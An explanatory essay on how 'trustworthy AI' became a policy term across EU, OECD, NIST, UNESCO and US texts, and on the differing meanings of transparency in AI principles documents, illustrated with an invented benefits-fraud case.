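# Trustworthy AI and the Principle of Transparency in AI Policy

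## How "trustworthy AI" became a term of policy

Trustworthy AI is artificial intelligence that meets a stated list of legal, ethical and technical requirements. Governments, international bodies and standards organisations began adopting the term in 2018 to describe the AI they want companies and public bodies to build and use. The lists differ, but nearly all of them include transparency, which broadly means that information about an AI system should be available. People should know when they are dealing with one, its makers should keep records of how they built and tested it, and someone should be able to explain why it produced a particular result.

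Many current systems meet that last demand poorly. They learn from large amounts of data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and often even their developers cannot fully explain how a system produced an output. Specialists disagree about whether such systems can count as trustworthy, and some think "trustworthy" is the wrong word for any machine.

### Trust, reliance and black boxes

Trusting someone means depending on them and expecting them to act well, without being able to control or fully check what they will do. Trustworthiness means deserving that trust. People often trust someone who doesn't deserve it, such as a successful swindler, and may not trust an honest newcomer who does. A government or company can therefore raise trust in a product, by advertising for instance, without making the product any better. Trust is warranted when the system or institution deserves it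 for the task at hand.

Reliance assumes less than trust does. Passengers rely on an aircraft because engineers have tested it and regulators have certified it. They do not assume that the aircraft has good intentions. If they trust anyone, they trust the engineers, the airline and the regulator. Critics of the phrase "trustworthy AI" usually start from this difference between reliance and trust.

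A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot readily understand. Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a neural network, a model made of many layers of simple calculations. Staff can read the application and the score, but the model computes the score using perhaps millions of numerical settings it acquired in training, and none of them corresponds to a reason a loan officer could give the applicant.

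Most of the texts in this history are principles documents, which state the values that AI should respect but carry no fines for ignoring them. A law creates duties that courts or regulators enforce. Some texts fall between the two, such as US executive orders, which bind government agencies but typically give citizens no right to sue if an agency disregards them.

### The labels that came first

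The word "trustworthy" was familiar in the software business long before it reached AI policy. In January 2002 Bill Gates sent Microsoft's staff a memo on "trustworthy computing", meaning computing as available, reliable and secure as electricity or the telephone. He was concerned about viruses and crashes, which he wanted to address through engineering.

When governments began writing AI strategies, between 2016 and 2018, "trustworthy AI" was one of several labels they could choose. "Ethical AI" was the broadest, but it was ambiguous because it could describe either AI whose makers respect moral values or a machine that is itself a moral agent. "Beneficial AI" came from researchers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, promoted it through a 2017 conference at Asilomar in California, and more than 5,700 people signed the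 resulting principles. There, the term was closely tied to technical safety research and questions about the long-term future. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, adopted "AI for good" for projects that serve the UN's development goals. "Responsible AI" described the conduct of people and organisations more than the properties of a system, and companies liked it.

None of these labels came with an agreed list of conditions that a system had to meet, but the European Union attached one to a fifth label, "trustworthy AI".

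### The EU expert group, 2018 to 2019

In April 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published an AI strategy with three parts: more investment, preparation for social and economic change, and a suitable ethical and legal framework. For the third part, it set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018, with 52 members from universities, business and civil society. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) gives an insider's account of what followed, since Smuha coordinated the group for the Commission. Several countries and private initiatives were already writing ethical principles for AI, and a firm that sold products across Europe could not tell which to follow. The Commission wanted a single framework that was concrete enough for developers to act on.

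The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had nine months for its work. It first met on 28 June 2018 and published a draft on 18 December. The *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* said that trustworthy AI should have an "ethical purpose", which covered fundamental rights, existing regulation and moral values, and should be technically robust. Under these two components, the group placed five principles (do good, do no harm, preserve human autonomy, be just, be explicable) and ten requirements.

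The European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018) reports that more than 500 comments arrived before the consultation closed on 1 February 2019. Many commenters thought that the draft did not clearly separate law from ethics, and this complaint changed the definition. The overlap confused readers at best, and at worst it looked like "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary ethical commitments to ward off binding rules. A company might think the law was optional if obeying it was listed among good intentions. According to Smuha, the group formed a small legal task force to revise the text so that it could not be read this way, and the task force split the first component in two.

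The final guidelines appeared on 8 April 2019 with the structure that later texts borrowed, trimmed or ignored. Trustworthy AI has three components:

- It is lawful: it complies with all applicable laws and regulations.
- It is ethical: it adheres to ethical principles and values.
- It is robust, technically and socially, because a well-meant system can still do harm by accident.

Each component is necessary, but none is sufficient on its own. A system can obey the law and still be untrustworthy because it manipulates its users, and a system with good aims is untrustworthy if it breaks down on slightly unusual inputs.

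The guidelines then set out four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means that processes should be transparent and decisions explainable as far as possible. The draft had included a fifth principle, doing good, which divided the group and was left out of the final version.

The group derived seven requirements from the four principles. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises them as the conditions a system should meet "in order to be deemed trustworthy". The first is that people keep control of the system and of their own decisions. The others are technical safety and robustness; privacy and sound data governance; transparency; fairness, which covers discrimination and access for people with disabilities; the well-being of society and the environment; and accountability, which includes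 audits and redress for people whom a system has harmed. Eight of the draft's ten requirements were combined in pairs, such as robustness with safety and privacy with data governance. Transparency and accountability stayed the same, and only societal and environmental well-being is a new heading.

Two other changes matter for what came later. The draft had referred to trustworthy AI "made in Europe", but commenters thought the framework should cover any AI that people in Europe encounter, wherever its makers are. The group also added that when requirements conflict, developers can trade some off against each other, but should not go ahead with the system in that form if no ethically acceptable compromise exists.

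The guidelines were voluntary, and the group knew that voluntary principles can become mere public relations. To address this, it wrote an assessment list of practical questions that organisations can ask themselves about each requirement. Organisations tested the list between June and December 2019, and the group published a final version in July 2020.

### What later texts kept and dropped

Ministers of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on 22 May 2019, six weeks after the EU guidelines. Forty-two countries signed up at once. In June the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed a set of principles drawn from the OECD's. Both texts call for "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI". The Recommendation defines five terms, including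 "AI system" and "stakeholders", but not "trustworthy AI".

In 2020, standards bodies and the US government adopted the phrase. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body for electrical standards published technical report 24028, an overview of trustworthiness in AI that defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. In December, the Trump administration issued *Executive Order 13960* (2020), which set out nine principles for federal agencies outside defence and intelligence. The order uses the word "trustworthy" only in its title, which refers to promoting "trustworthy artificial intelligence".

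In November 2021, UNESCO adopted a recommendation on AI ethics that describes trustworthiness as essential if AI is to work for the good of humanity. In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* contains the most developed list of the characteristics of trustworthy AI outside Europe. The EU's AI Act followed in 2024, and its first article says that one purpose of the law is to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI.

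| Text | Force | What it kept of the 2019 definition | What it dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Political commitment by states | Most of the content, regrouped under five principles | The definition, the three components, the assessment list |
| G20, 2019 | Political statement | The phrase and the OECD's principles | Any definition |
| ISO technical report, 2020 | Information for industry | Technical robustness and the idea of verification | Lawfulness and ethics as conditions |
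| Trump administration, 2020 | Binds most federal agencies | Lawfulness, accuracy, safety, transparency, accountability | Fairness and social well-being as separate principles |
| UNESCO, 2021 | Political commitment by states | Human rights and ethical values | The definition and the three components |
| NIST, 2023 | Voluntary | Robustness, fairness, privacy, transparency, accountability | Lawfulness as a component |
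| EU AI Act, 2024 | Law | The seven requirements, partly as duties for high-risk systems | Ethics as a condition for every system |

The EU group and NIST differ not only in what they list but in how the items combine. The EU group considers a system trustworthy only if it meets every component, whereas NIST treats trustworthiness as a matter of degree. NIST describes a trustworthy system as valid and reliable, meaning that it does its intended job and keeps doing it. The system is also safe, can resist attacks and recover from them, protects privacy, and treats people fairly, with harmful bias kept in check. Users can make sense of its outputs, and the people behind it are accountable and open about how it works. Validity and reliability form the base, since a system that does not work cannot be trusted. The other characteristics have to be balanced according to context, and they rarely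 all apply. NIST expects that an organisation may, for instance, have to choose between predictive accuracy and a model that people can interpret, and it leaves that choice to the organisation's judgement. An opaque but accurate system might therefore be acceptable in one setting but not in another.

A technical agency writing voluntary guidance for many industries has reason to leave out lawfulness. It has no authority over what the law requires, and companies must obey the law whatever the guidance contains. The European group put lawfulness first so that nobody would mistake its voluntary text for a replacement for the law.

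### Why the phrase travelled

The link between the EU and OECD texts is the best documented. Smuha reports that several experts sat on both groups and that the Commission took part in the OECD's. In her view, the OECD adopted the concept that the EU group had put forward. The OECD's chronology complicates that a little. Its digital policy committee agreed in May 2018 to convene experts on principles "to foster trust in and adoption of AI", a month before the EU group existed. It approved its draft on 14 and 15 March 2019, before the EU group had published its final text. Anything the OECD borrowed must therefore have come from the EU group's December draft or from the participants themselves. This may partly explain why the OECD's Recommendation uses the phrase "trustworthy AI" without the three components, which nobody had made public when the committee approved its draft.

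The only evidence that the EU influenced American use of the phrase is timing, which is consistent with such influence but does not prove it. The White House's main AI report of 2016 did not use "trustworthy AI". An executive order of February 2019, two months after the EU draft, referred to "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems", and several federal documents used "trustworthy AI" over the following two years. But other American documents from the same months did not use it, and so many similar labels were in use that US officials could have arrived at this one independently. Even when the EU and the United States jointly affirmed their commitment to trustworthy AI, at the first meeting of their Trade and Technology Council in 2021, they referred to the OECD's principles and not to the EU's guidelines.

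The term plausibly spread because dozens of governments were writing AI strategies around 2019, under pressure to have one and with little settled policy to draw on. "Trustworthy AI" was easy to understand, nobody opposed it, and it came with a finished framework. Within the EU, the Commission had also asked member states to coordinate, and Czechia, Luxembourg, Malta and the Netherlands all used the concept in their strategies. This explanation does not depend on the EU having great power over other governments. Scholars speak of a "Brussels effect" when foreign governments and firms come to follow EU rules, but in this case the wording spread much further than the rules did.

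When a text uses "trustworthy AI" without defining it and refers back to another text that does not define it either, as the G20's does, the reader cannot tell what a system must do to qualify. AI laws generally do not reserve the term for systems that meet particular criteria, so a company can apply it to a product that meets none of the seven requirements.

### How far governments and researchers agree

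*Trust Issues* (Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco, 2024) compared how Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States use the terms grouped under "trustworthy AI". The researchers read ten official documents and marked every passage on a relevant theme. Six terms appeared consistently: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. The paper found differences in what governments meant by these terms but no substantial disagreement, which suggests that the phrase "trustworthy AI" has not become empty.

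Only one of the ten documents, the 2020 executive order, has "trustworthy" in its title. Australia wrote about AI ethics, Canada about responsible use and Japan about human-centric AI. The content had converged even where the labels differed, which suggests that the phrase mattered less to that convergence than its popularity implies. The sample favours agreement, though, because it draws on close allies of the United States that had all signed the OECD Recommendation and leaves out China and the EU.

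The five governments use the same headings but differ on the details. In Canada, fairness mainly means fair procedure: an impartial decision-maker, a chance to be heard, and reasons for the decision. Japan lists grounds on which AI must not discriminate, such as race, gender and religion. All five governments want people to know when they are dealing with AI, but Canada makes an exception for systems whose effects are brief and reversible. Four of the five expect people affected by a decision to receive an explanation, while Japan leaves this to be decided case by case, so a company could meet one government's standard of explainability and fall short of another's.

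For the research side, Toney-Wails and colleagues merged six databases and used a classifier to identify about 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021. About one in seven of these (322,209) had a title or abstract containing at least one term from a list based on NIST's framework. The researchers counted the terms and then read the 50 most cited papers of 2021 for each term, 650 in all.

By these counts, few technical papers named the qualities that governments were asking for most insistently. In 2021, "reliability" appeared in 14,812 papers and "accountability" in 276. Transparency, fairness and explainability were also among the rarest terms, while robustness, safety, security and bias were common.

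The raw numbers exaggerate the gap somewhat, because researchers also use many of these words in other senses. Nearly two thirds of the papers that the team read under "bias" used the word in a technical sense unrelated to unfair treatment, either "inductive bias" (the assumptions a model needs in order to learn) or "weights and biases" (its numerical settings). About a third of the "reliability" papers dealt with AI that makes something else more reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine. "Accountability" has no such technical meaning, so its low count is probably more accurate. The papers that used it mostly discussed the concept and why it matters, and few proposed a way to achieve it.

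### Trust as an economic aim

The founding texts give two reasons for wanting trustworthy AI. One is to protect people, and the other, which the texts state openly, is to get people to use it.

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence judged that the benefits of AI outweigh its risks on the whole, but argued that if AI did not demonstrably deserve trust, citizens and consumers might hold back and Europe would lose much of the economic gain. It added that ethics could help to "develop a unique brand of AI" and make Europe a leader in secure and ethical technology. The OECD wants to turn trustworthiness into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". The Trump administration said in 2020 that the adoption and acceptance of AI would "depend significantly on public trust", and that agencies therefore had to use AI in ways that foster it.

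The argument is that trustworthy systems will earn trust and that trust will bring adoption. The texts offer little evidence for either claim about how people behave. The first is more doubtful, because it assumes that the public can tell a trustworthy system from one that only looks trustworthy. If people cannot, a seller can get the commercial benefit from a reassuring label at far lower cost than from meeting the requirements. The economic motive therefore supports the aim of protecting people only as long as someone can check which systems are trustworthy, which is a large part of why transparency matters so much in these documents.

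### The phrase in 2025 and 2026

The phrase is still in use, though less evenly than in its first years. The OECD revised its Recommendation in 2023 and 2024, largely to take account of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content), and the 2026 text still uses "trustworthy AI" in the headings of both its parts. In the EU, the phrase is part of the AI Act's stated purpose. The declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025 listed AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy" among its priorities, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it.

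The US and British governments changed their vocabulary most. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and three days later he signed one titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that February, and in June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names, which had never included "trustworthy".

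The older American texts stayed in place. In July 2025 the White House issued an order against ideological bias in the AI models that agencies buy, and presented it as building on Executive Order 13960. NIST still published its characteristics of trustworthy AI in July 2026, with a notice that a revision was in progress. In its AI action plan of July 2025, the administration had asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework that lists them, but had not asked it to drop the term "trustworthy AI".

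## What principles documents mean by transparency

Nearly every list of AI principles includes transparency, for practical reasons. A woman whose loan application a bank has refused, for example, can properly contest the refusal only if she knows that a model scored her and what it got wrong, such as counting a debt she has since repaid. The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, from the EU's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, state, "Without such information, a decision cannot be duly contested." UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* says that if people cannot effectively challenge decisions based on AI outputs, they may lose their right to a fair trial and an effective remedy.

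Many faults show up only across thousands of decisions, so an applicant who sees just one cannot detect them. A model that scores everyone in one district slightly too low, for example, will look normal in each file. To find that kind of error, an auditor needs records of the training data, the tests and the past scores. NIST makes the same argument more generally. It accepts that a transparent system may still be inaccurate, insecure or unfair, but argues that it is hard to tell whether an opaque system has those faults, and harder to keep checking as the system changes. On this view, the other requirements all depend on transparency because outsiders cannot verify them without it.

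Most members of the public will never test an AI system or read an audit file, so they have to judge it by what companies and public bodies publish and by whether someone independent has checked that information. Without it, they may still trust a system, but they have no grounds to. Whether more information leads people to trust the right systems is a separate, empirical question.

An applicant who has been refused needs the reasons for that decision, an auditor needs records of many decisions, and the public needs published facts about the organisation. Principles documents use the word "transparency" for all three requirements, which causes most of the difficulty in reading them.

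### The EU guidelines of 2019

The expert group dealt with transparency twice, as part of the ethical principle of explicability and again as one of the seven requirements.

Under the principle, organisations must openly communicate what a system can do and what it is for. They must also explain decisions, "to the extent possible", to the people directly or indirectly affected. Because that qualifier applies only to decisions, an organisation cannot cite the complexity of its model as a reason for hiding the model's purpose.

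The requirement covers the data, the system and the business model, and it has three parts. One is traceability, which means that developers should document their data sets, how they gathered and labelled the data, the algorithms they used and the decisions the system made. When a decision turns out to be wrong, people can use these records to find the cause and try to prevent future errors.

Explainability covers both the technical process and the human choices around it, such as where to use the system. People whose lives are significantly affected by a system should be able to demand an explanation of how it reaches its decisions. The explanation should be timely and suited to the listener, who may be a layperson, a regulator or a researcher. The organisation should also explain how far the system influences the organisation's own decisions, why it designed the system as it did and why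 it uses it. The group added that making a system more explainable may make it less accurate, though some researchers dispute this trade-off.

Communication mainly means being honest with users. An AI system should not present itself as human, and people have a right to know when they are interacting with AI. Where fundamental rights require it, they should be able to choose a human instead. Users and professionals should also learn what the system can and cannot do, which may include its accuracy.

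In the part on explainability, the group wrote that technical explainability requires that human beings can understand and trace a system's decisions. Nobody can do that in full for a large neural network, so the requirement seems to rule out a great deal of modern AI. The group had already dealt with this problem in a short passage under the principle of explicability.

In that passage, the group concedes that organisations cannot always explain why a model produced an output or which combination of inputs contributed to it. It calls these cases "black box" algorithms and says that they need special attention. Organisations may then have to take other measures, such as traceability, auditability, and open communication about what the system can do, and the system as a whole must still respect fundamental rights. The group adds that how much explicability a system needs depends on the context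 and on how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. For example, a poor shopping recommendation raises little ethical concern compared with a poor assessment of whether a prisoner should get parole.

An opaque system can therefore meet the guidelines, since an organisation can provide all three substitutes (logging outputs, admitting auditors and publishing error rates) even if nobody can explain how the system works.

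The passage does not settle what should happen when a parole model is itself a black box. On a lenient reading, the high stakes mean that its operator must strengthen the other safeguards, with fuller records and more frequent audits. On a strict reading, some decisions are so serious that an operator who cannot explain them should not use the system. The wording fits both readings. The group's general rule that developers should not go ahead when no ethically acceptable compromise exists favours the strict one, but the group set no threshold. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019) reported that stakeholders had welcomed the guidelines' concrete guidance for developers and users, but this passage offers little to a developer with an unexplainable model and a high-stakes use.

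The passage also treats opacity as inherent in the system, although it often results from the choice of model. A company may use a neural network where a short scoring table would work nearly as well. The group covered this point only in the assessment list, where it asks developers whether they tried to use the simplest and most interpretable model possible.

### The OECD, UNESCO and NIST

The OECD covers transparency and explainability together in principle 1.3. The OECD asks everyone actively involved in building or running an AI system to provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context, and consistent with the state of art". This information is meant to give people a general understanding of AI systems, make them aware when they are interacting with one, help those affected by an output understand it, and enable those harmed by an output to challenge it.

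OECD ministers revised the transparency principle in May 2024. In the 2019 version, the clause on challenging a decision called for "plain and easy-to-understand information" about the factors and logic behind it. The revision moved this provision to the clause on understanding decisions and limited it to cases "where feasible and useful". The clause on challenging a decision now requires only information that makes a challenge possible. General information must now include a system's capabilities and limitations, and the plain-language account may also cover data sources and the processes that led to AI-generated content.

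The revision thus calls for more kinds of information but weakens people's entitlement to a plain explanation of the reasons. Commentators have described it differently. *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation* presents the change as enhancing transparency by making information clear and meaningful. Digital Policy Alert, a project that tracks digital regulation, reported that the plain-language clause had moved from the provision on understanding an AI system's output to the one on challenging it, when it had moved the other way.

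UNESCO's member states went further in 2021. They want people to know whenever AI informs or makes a decision about them, and to be able to ask for more information when the decision affects their safety or human rights. People should have access to the reasons for any decision that affects their rights and freedoms, and be able to put their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct the decision. A meaningful explanation should come with the decision unless the application's effect on the person is temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low risk. Developers should commit to making their algorithms explainable.

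UNESCO's text allows transparency to be balanced against privacy, safety or security, and makes the level of explanation depend on context and impact. It has no passage like the European one on black boxes, in which the EU group lists substitutes for an explanation. Instead, UNESCO's members accept that a lack of transparency may limit the areas where organisations can lawfully use a system, which is close to the strict reading of the European passage.

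NIST divides the subject differently. It pairs transparency with accountability and puts explainability with interpretability, as two separate characteristics of a trustworthy system. Transparency answers the question of what happened in the system, explainability how the system reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what the result means for the user. In the loan example, a bank is transparent if it discloses that a model scored the application, what data the developers trained it on and who decided to use it. It provides explainability if it can describe how the model turns an application into a score, and interpretability if it can tell the applicant that a score of 540 means a high estimated risk of default and that her short credit history caused most of it. (Computer scientists often use "interpretable" more narrowly, for a model simple enough that a person can follow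 its whole calculation.)

The separation helps an organisation with an opaque model see that it still owes almost everything under transparency, because it can disclose facts about data, design and responsibility even if nobody can explain the model. The OECD's joint heading makes this easier to miss. NIST's account of explanation starts from an assumption, not stated in the other documents, that people perceive risk in an AI system because they cannot make sense of its output. If so, a good explanation would reassure them. But the woman with the repaid debt is worried because the bank is wrong, and a clear explanation should make her more worried.

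### Notice, documentation, explanation and organisational disclosure

The demands for transparency in these documents fall into four groups, which differ in who has to act, who benefits and how much room the drafters left for exceptions.

Notice means telling people that they are dealing with AI, or with something AI made, and what the system can and cannot do. The duty falls mostly on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, because it deals with people directly. The provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, has to tell the deployer about capabilities and limits. Giving notice takes little effort and requires no understanding of the model, and the duty is only mildly qualified. The OECD's commentary *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* says disclosure should be proportionate to the importance of the interaction. It adds that as AI becomes ubiquitous,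 disclosure may become less desirable, effective or feasible in some cases.

The texts differ on when people should be told that AI is being used. The EU group's right to be informed concerns people who interact with an AI system, so it does not cover someone whose file a model scores in a back office. UNESCO's version does cover that person, because it applies to any decision that AI informs. So does the OECD's commentary, which mentions predictions, recommendations and decisions as well as chatbots.

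Documentation means records that let others trace how an output arose. Providers should record data, design and testing, and deployers should record what the system decided and what staff did with the result. The main readers are auditors and regulators, along with the organisation's own engineers when something breaks. The EU group asks for documentation "to the best possible standard". The OECD's 2024 revision moved traceability from the principle on robustness to the one on accountability. NIST wants organisations to record the provenance of their training data and, where possible, to trace decisions back to subsets of it, but tells them to consider the resources this takes. In its 2020 order, the Trump administration asked US federal agencies for well-documented systems "as appropriate and to the extent practicable".

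Explanation means an account of why the system gave a particular output. The deployer owes it to the person whom the output affects, and in practice to its own staff as well, since a caseworker who does not know why a model flagged a file can hardly explain it to anyone else. The provider often has to build in the means of producing this account. Explanation has by far the most qualifiers of any of the demands. The EU group asks for it "to the extent possible" and limits the right to demand it to cases with significant effects. The OECD asks for it "where feasible and useful", and also makes it depend on the context and the state of the art. The OECD's commentary gives further reasons for restraint, noting that explainability may reduce accuracy, privacy or security, and that the expense may put small firms at a disadvantage. UNESCO makes a narrower exception, for effects that are brief,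 reversible or low risk.

Organisational disclosure means the information that a company or public body publishes about its models, uses of AI and safeguards. It is the least developed of the four. The EU group wants explanations of why an organisation deploys a system to "be available", but does not say to whom. UNESCO's members want governments to carry out ethical impact assessments and open them to the public where appropriate. They also call for enforceable rules on access to information of public interest held by private companies. The 2020 order requires federal agencies to disclose their use of AI to Congress and the public as far as practicable.

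The qualifiers set different limits on transparency. "To the extent possible" and "consistent with the state of art" refer to what science can do, so the requirement grows as methods improve. A company that could not explain its model in 2019 may have to try again with newer tools. "Feasible" and "practicable" bring in cost, and a firm can always say that its budget is tight. "Useful" is the loosest, because the organisation that would have to provide the information also decides whether the recipient would find it useful. None of these texts sets up a body to review that judgement.

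### How often the documents ask for transparency

Several research teams have counted the documents that call for transparency, and all report high figures. The best known count is by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*. There is no central register of AI guidelines, so they searched web pages that collect such documents, checked Google results for six phrases such as "AI principles", and followed citations in the documents they found. They stopped on 23 April 2019 with 84 documents in five European languages, 88% of them published after 2016. One researcher tagged every relevant passage, and two then grouped the tags into ethical principles.

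Transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73 of the 84 documents (87%), followed by justice and fairness in 68. No principle appeared in all of them. The sample is heavily Western. The United States and Britain produced 34 of the documents, and African and South American countries are represented only through international bodies.

The figure of 73 should be read with some care because it combines eight different tags: transparency, explainability, explicability, understandability, interpretability, communication, disclosure and "showing". It could include both a company that promised to tell customers when they were talking to a chatbot and a data protection authority that wanted access to source code.

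*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 guidelines and counted transparency or openness separately from explainability or interpretability. Fifteen guidelines called for transparency or openness, ten (fewer than half) called for explainability or interpretability, and only seven called for both. If the two categories were merged, 18 of the 21 would count, or 86%, which is almost exactly the share Jobin and colleagues found. Much of the apparent consensus therefore depends on how broadly the category is defined.

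*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa and colleagues, 2022), a later and larger review, covers 200 guidelines and recommendations. Transparency was again the most common principle, appearing in 82.5% of them, but this category is wider still because it includes auditability along with transparency and explainability. The review also cites an earlier study of 36 prominent documents, in which the share was 94%. The samples overlap, so the three figures do not independently confirm one another, but they are enough to conclude that a large majority of principles documents include transparency in some form.

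### Agreement on the word, disagreement on the content

Jobin and colleagues found less agreement among the 73 documents about what organisations should reveal, and they cite only a handful for each kind of information. Seven want organisations to disclose the limits of their systems, four how they use data, and three the source code. One document each calls for disclosing the fact that AI is used, the evidence for using it and its possible impact. The documents also favoured different methods depending on who issued them. Audits were proposed mainly by data protection authorities and non-profit organisations, whose work is to check on others. Private companies mostly suggested technical solutions, which they would build and run themselves.

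The documents also give different reasons for transparency. Jobin and colleagues name preventing harm and improving AI as the main ones, citing ten documents. They cite twelve that present transparency as a way to foster trust, six that mention legal benefits, and six that connect it with dialogue, participation or democracy. Some documents appear under several headings, and together the citations cover 24 of the 73. If those citations are complete, two thirds of the documents call for transparency without giving a reason.

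Twelve is a low number for a field organised around trust. Even counting one more document that Jobin and colleagues cite elsewhere as demanding transparency to build trust, fewer than one in five of the documents that call for transparency link it to trust. Some documents in the sample oppose parts of this link. One warns against excessive trust in AI, and another suggests that AI should meet public expectations and that demanding understandability is the wrong approach.

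National guidelines also vary widely in what they ask for. Hooper and Lunn (2024), in *A Scoping Review of Transparency and Explainability in AI Ethics Guidelines*, took one document for each of ten leading AI countries and extracted every passage on the two subjects. The passages are short, ranging from 73 to 601 words, and half of the documents spend fewer than 130 words on the subject. That is enough to endorse explanation but leaves little room to define it.

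The excerpts show how differently governments approach transparency. China's principles call for continuous improvement in transparency and interpretability but set no minimum. Israel's policy warns that broad explainability requirements might be technically complex, expensive and bad for innovation. Britain's framework treats context as essential and calls for explanations suited to the audience, whether expert or non-expert. Hooper and Lunn read the ten documents as largely complementary, but an official applying the Israeli text and one applying the British text could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same system. Hooper and Lunn also selected their documents loosely, taking the first suitable Google result for each country, and one text they quote comes from Bayerischer Rundfunk, a Bavarian public broadcaster, rather than a national government. A more careful comparison of five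 governments by Toney-Wails and colleagues also suggests that approaches differ.

The word "transparency" can attract this much support because endorsing it doesn't require anyone to give anything up. A software company, a privacy regulator and a trade union can all sign the same sentence, and their disagreement appears only when someone makes a specific demand, such as access to source code. The OECD had hoped to avoid this vagueness. Its *Evolving with innovation* explains that the organisation chose specific terms such as "transparency" and "explainability" over the broader "ethics" because ethical values differ between cultures. Yet the OECD begins its commentary on principle 1.3 by acknowledging that transparency "carries multiple meanings".

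### A flagged benefits claim

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A benefits agency licenses a model from a software company to look for fraud and error in housing claims. The company trained the model, a neural network, on past investigations. The model scores every claim from 0 to 100, and any claim above 80 goes to a caseworker, who can suspend payment while the agency investigates. One woman's claim scores 87, and the caseworker suspends her payments. Neither the agency nor the company can say exactly why the model gave her claim that score.

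The claimant wants to know why her money has stopped, and the caseworker wants to know how seriously to take a score of 87. An auditor wants to know whether the model makes systematic mistakes, and the public wants to know whether the agency should be using it. The table shows what each document would have the agency or the company provide.

| Document | Claimant | Caseworker | Auditor | Public |
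|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, 2019 | A suitable explanation, or other safeguards if the model is a black box | What the model can do, where it fails, how accurate it is | Records of data, labelling, algorithms and decisions, with independent audit | How far the model shapes decisions and why the agency uses it |
| OECD, 2024 | The fact that AI played a part, the data and factors "where feasible and useful", and enough to challenge the result | What the model can do and where it fails | Traceable data sets, processes and decisions | General information about the system, but usually no source code |
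| UNESCO, 2021 | The fact that AI informed the decision, the reasons, a meaningful explanation, and a designated official who can correct it | Enough insight to review and correct the decision | Algorithms, data and design processes, with external review | The impact assessment where appropriate, and possibly code or data in serious cases |
| NIST, 2023 | Information suited to her role, with a description of why the model flagged her | An account of how the model works, suited to the caseworker's skills, and notice of harmful errors | The origin of the training data, the model's structure, and who made which decisions | No specific provision |

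The documents differ most in the claimant's column. Under the OECD's principle, the agency could send her a letter saying that an automated system had selected her claim and that the agency could not feasibly give the factors behind the score, and explaining how to appeal. The EU guidelines would allow much the same letter if the agency also kept good records, opened the system to audit and was candid about error rates. On a strict reading of the black-box passage, though, that might not be enough for a person who may lose her home. UNESCO's text would not allow such a letter. She should get a meaningful explanation along with the decision, because missing the rent is neither low risk nor easy to reverse.

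The OECD commentary suggests forms an explanation might take. The agency could give the main factors, give the factors that decided the matter, or explain why the model did not flag a neighbour in similar circumstances. All of these require knowing which factors affected the model's output, and the agency would have to estimate them with a separate method. If the estimate were wrong, the claimant would contest reasons in her appeal that had nothing to do with her score.

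Whatever the model is like, the agency can still honestly explain why the payments were suspended, because a caseworker made that decision and can give reasons. If the investigation finds an undeclared salary, the agency can cite it in the letter, and the claimant can show payslips to prove the finding wrong. This is ordinary administrative practice and requires no insight into the neural network. But it does not tell her why the agency picked her claim and left thousands of others alone. Suppose the model flags single mothers twice as often as other claimants with the same rate of fraud. The agency could then give a correct reason in every letter while still placing an unfair burden of suspicion on one group. No claimant could discover this from her own explanation, but an auditor could discover it from the agency's records, without any explanation of the model.

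Documentation that the claimant never sees may therefore help her more than a doubtful explanation given to her. This is the best argument for the substitutes in the EU guidelines, but it holds only if someone audits the records, which a voluntary text cannot ensure.

### Privacy, trade secrets and gaming

The agency could have legitimate reasons to refuse some of these requests. Its training data consist of other people's benefit files, including those of people it once investigated. Publishing the files would expose those people, and even an explanation that compares the claimant with her neighbour could reveal the neighbour's income. The principles documents all address this conflict, usually by matching the information to the recipient. The OECD calls for explanations that respect data protection obligations. NIST warns that organisations may have to choose between interpretability and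 privacy, and leaves the choice to them. UNESCO's Recommendation refers to information appropriate to each recipient. In the example, an auditor bound by confidentiality could see all the files, while the claimant would see only her own.

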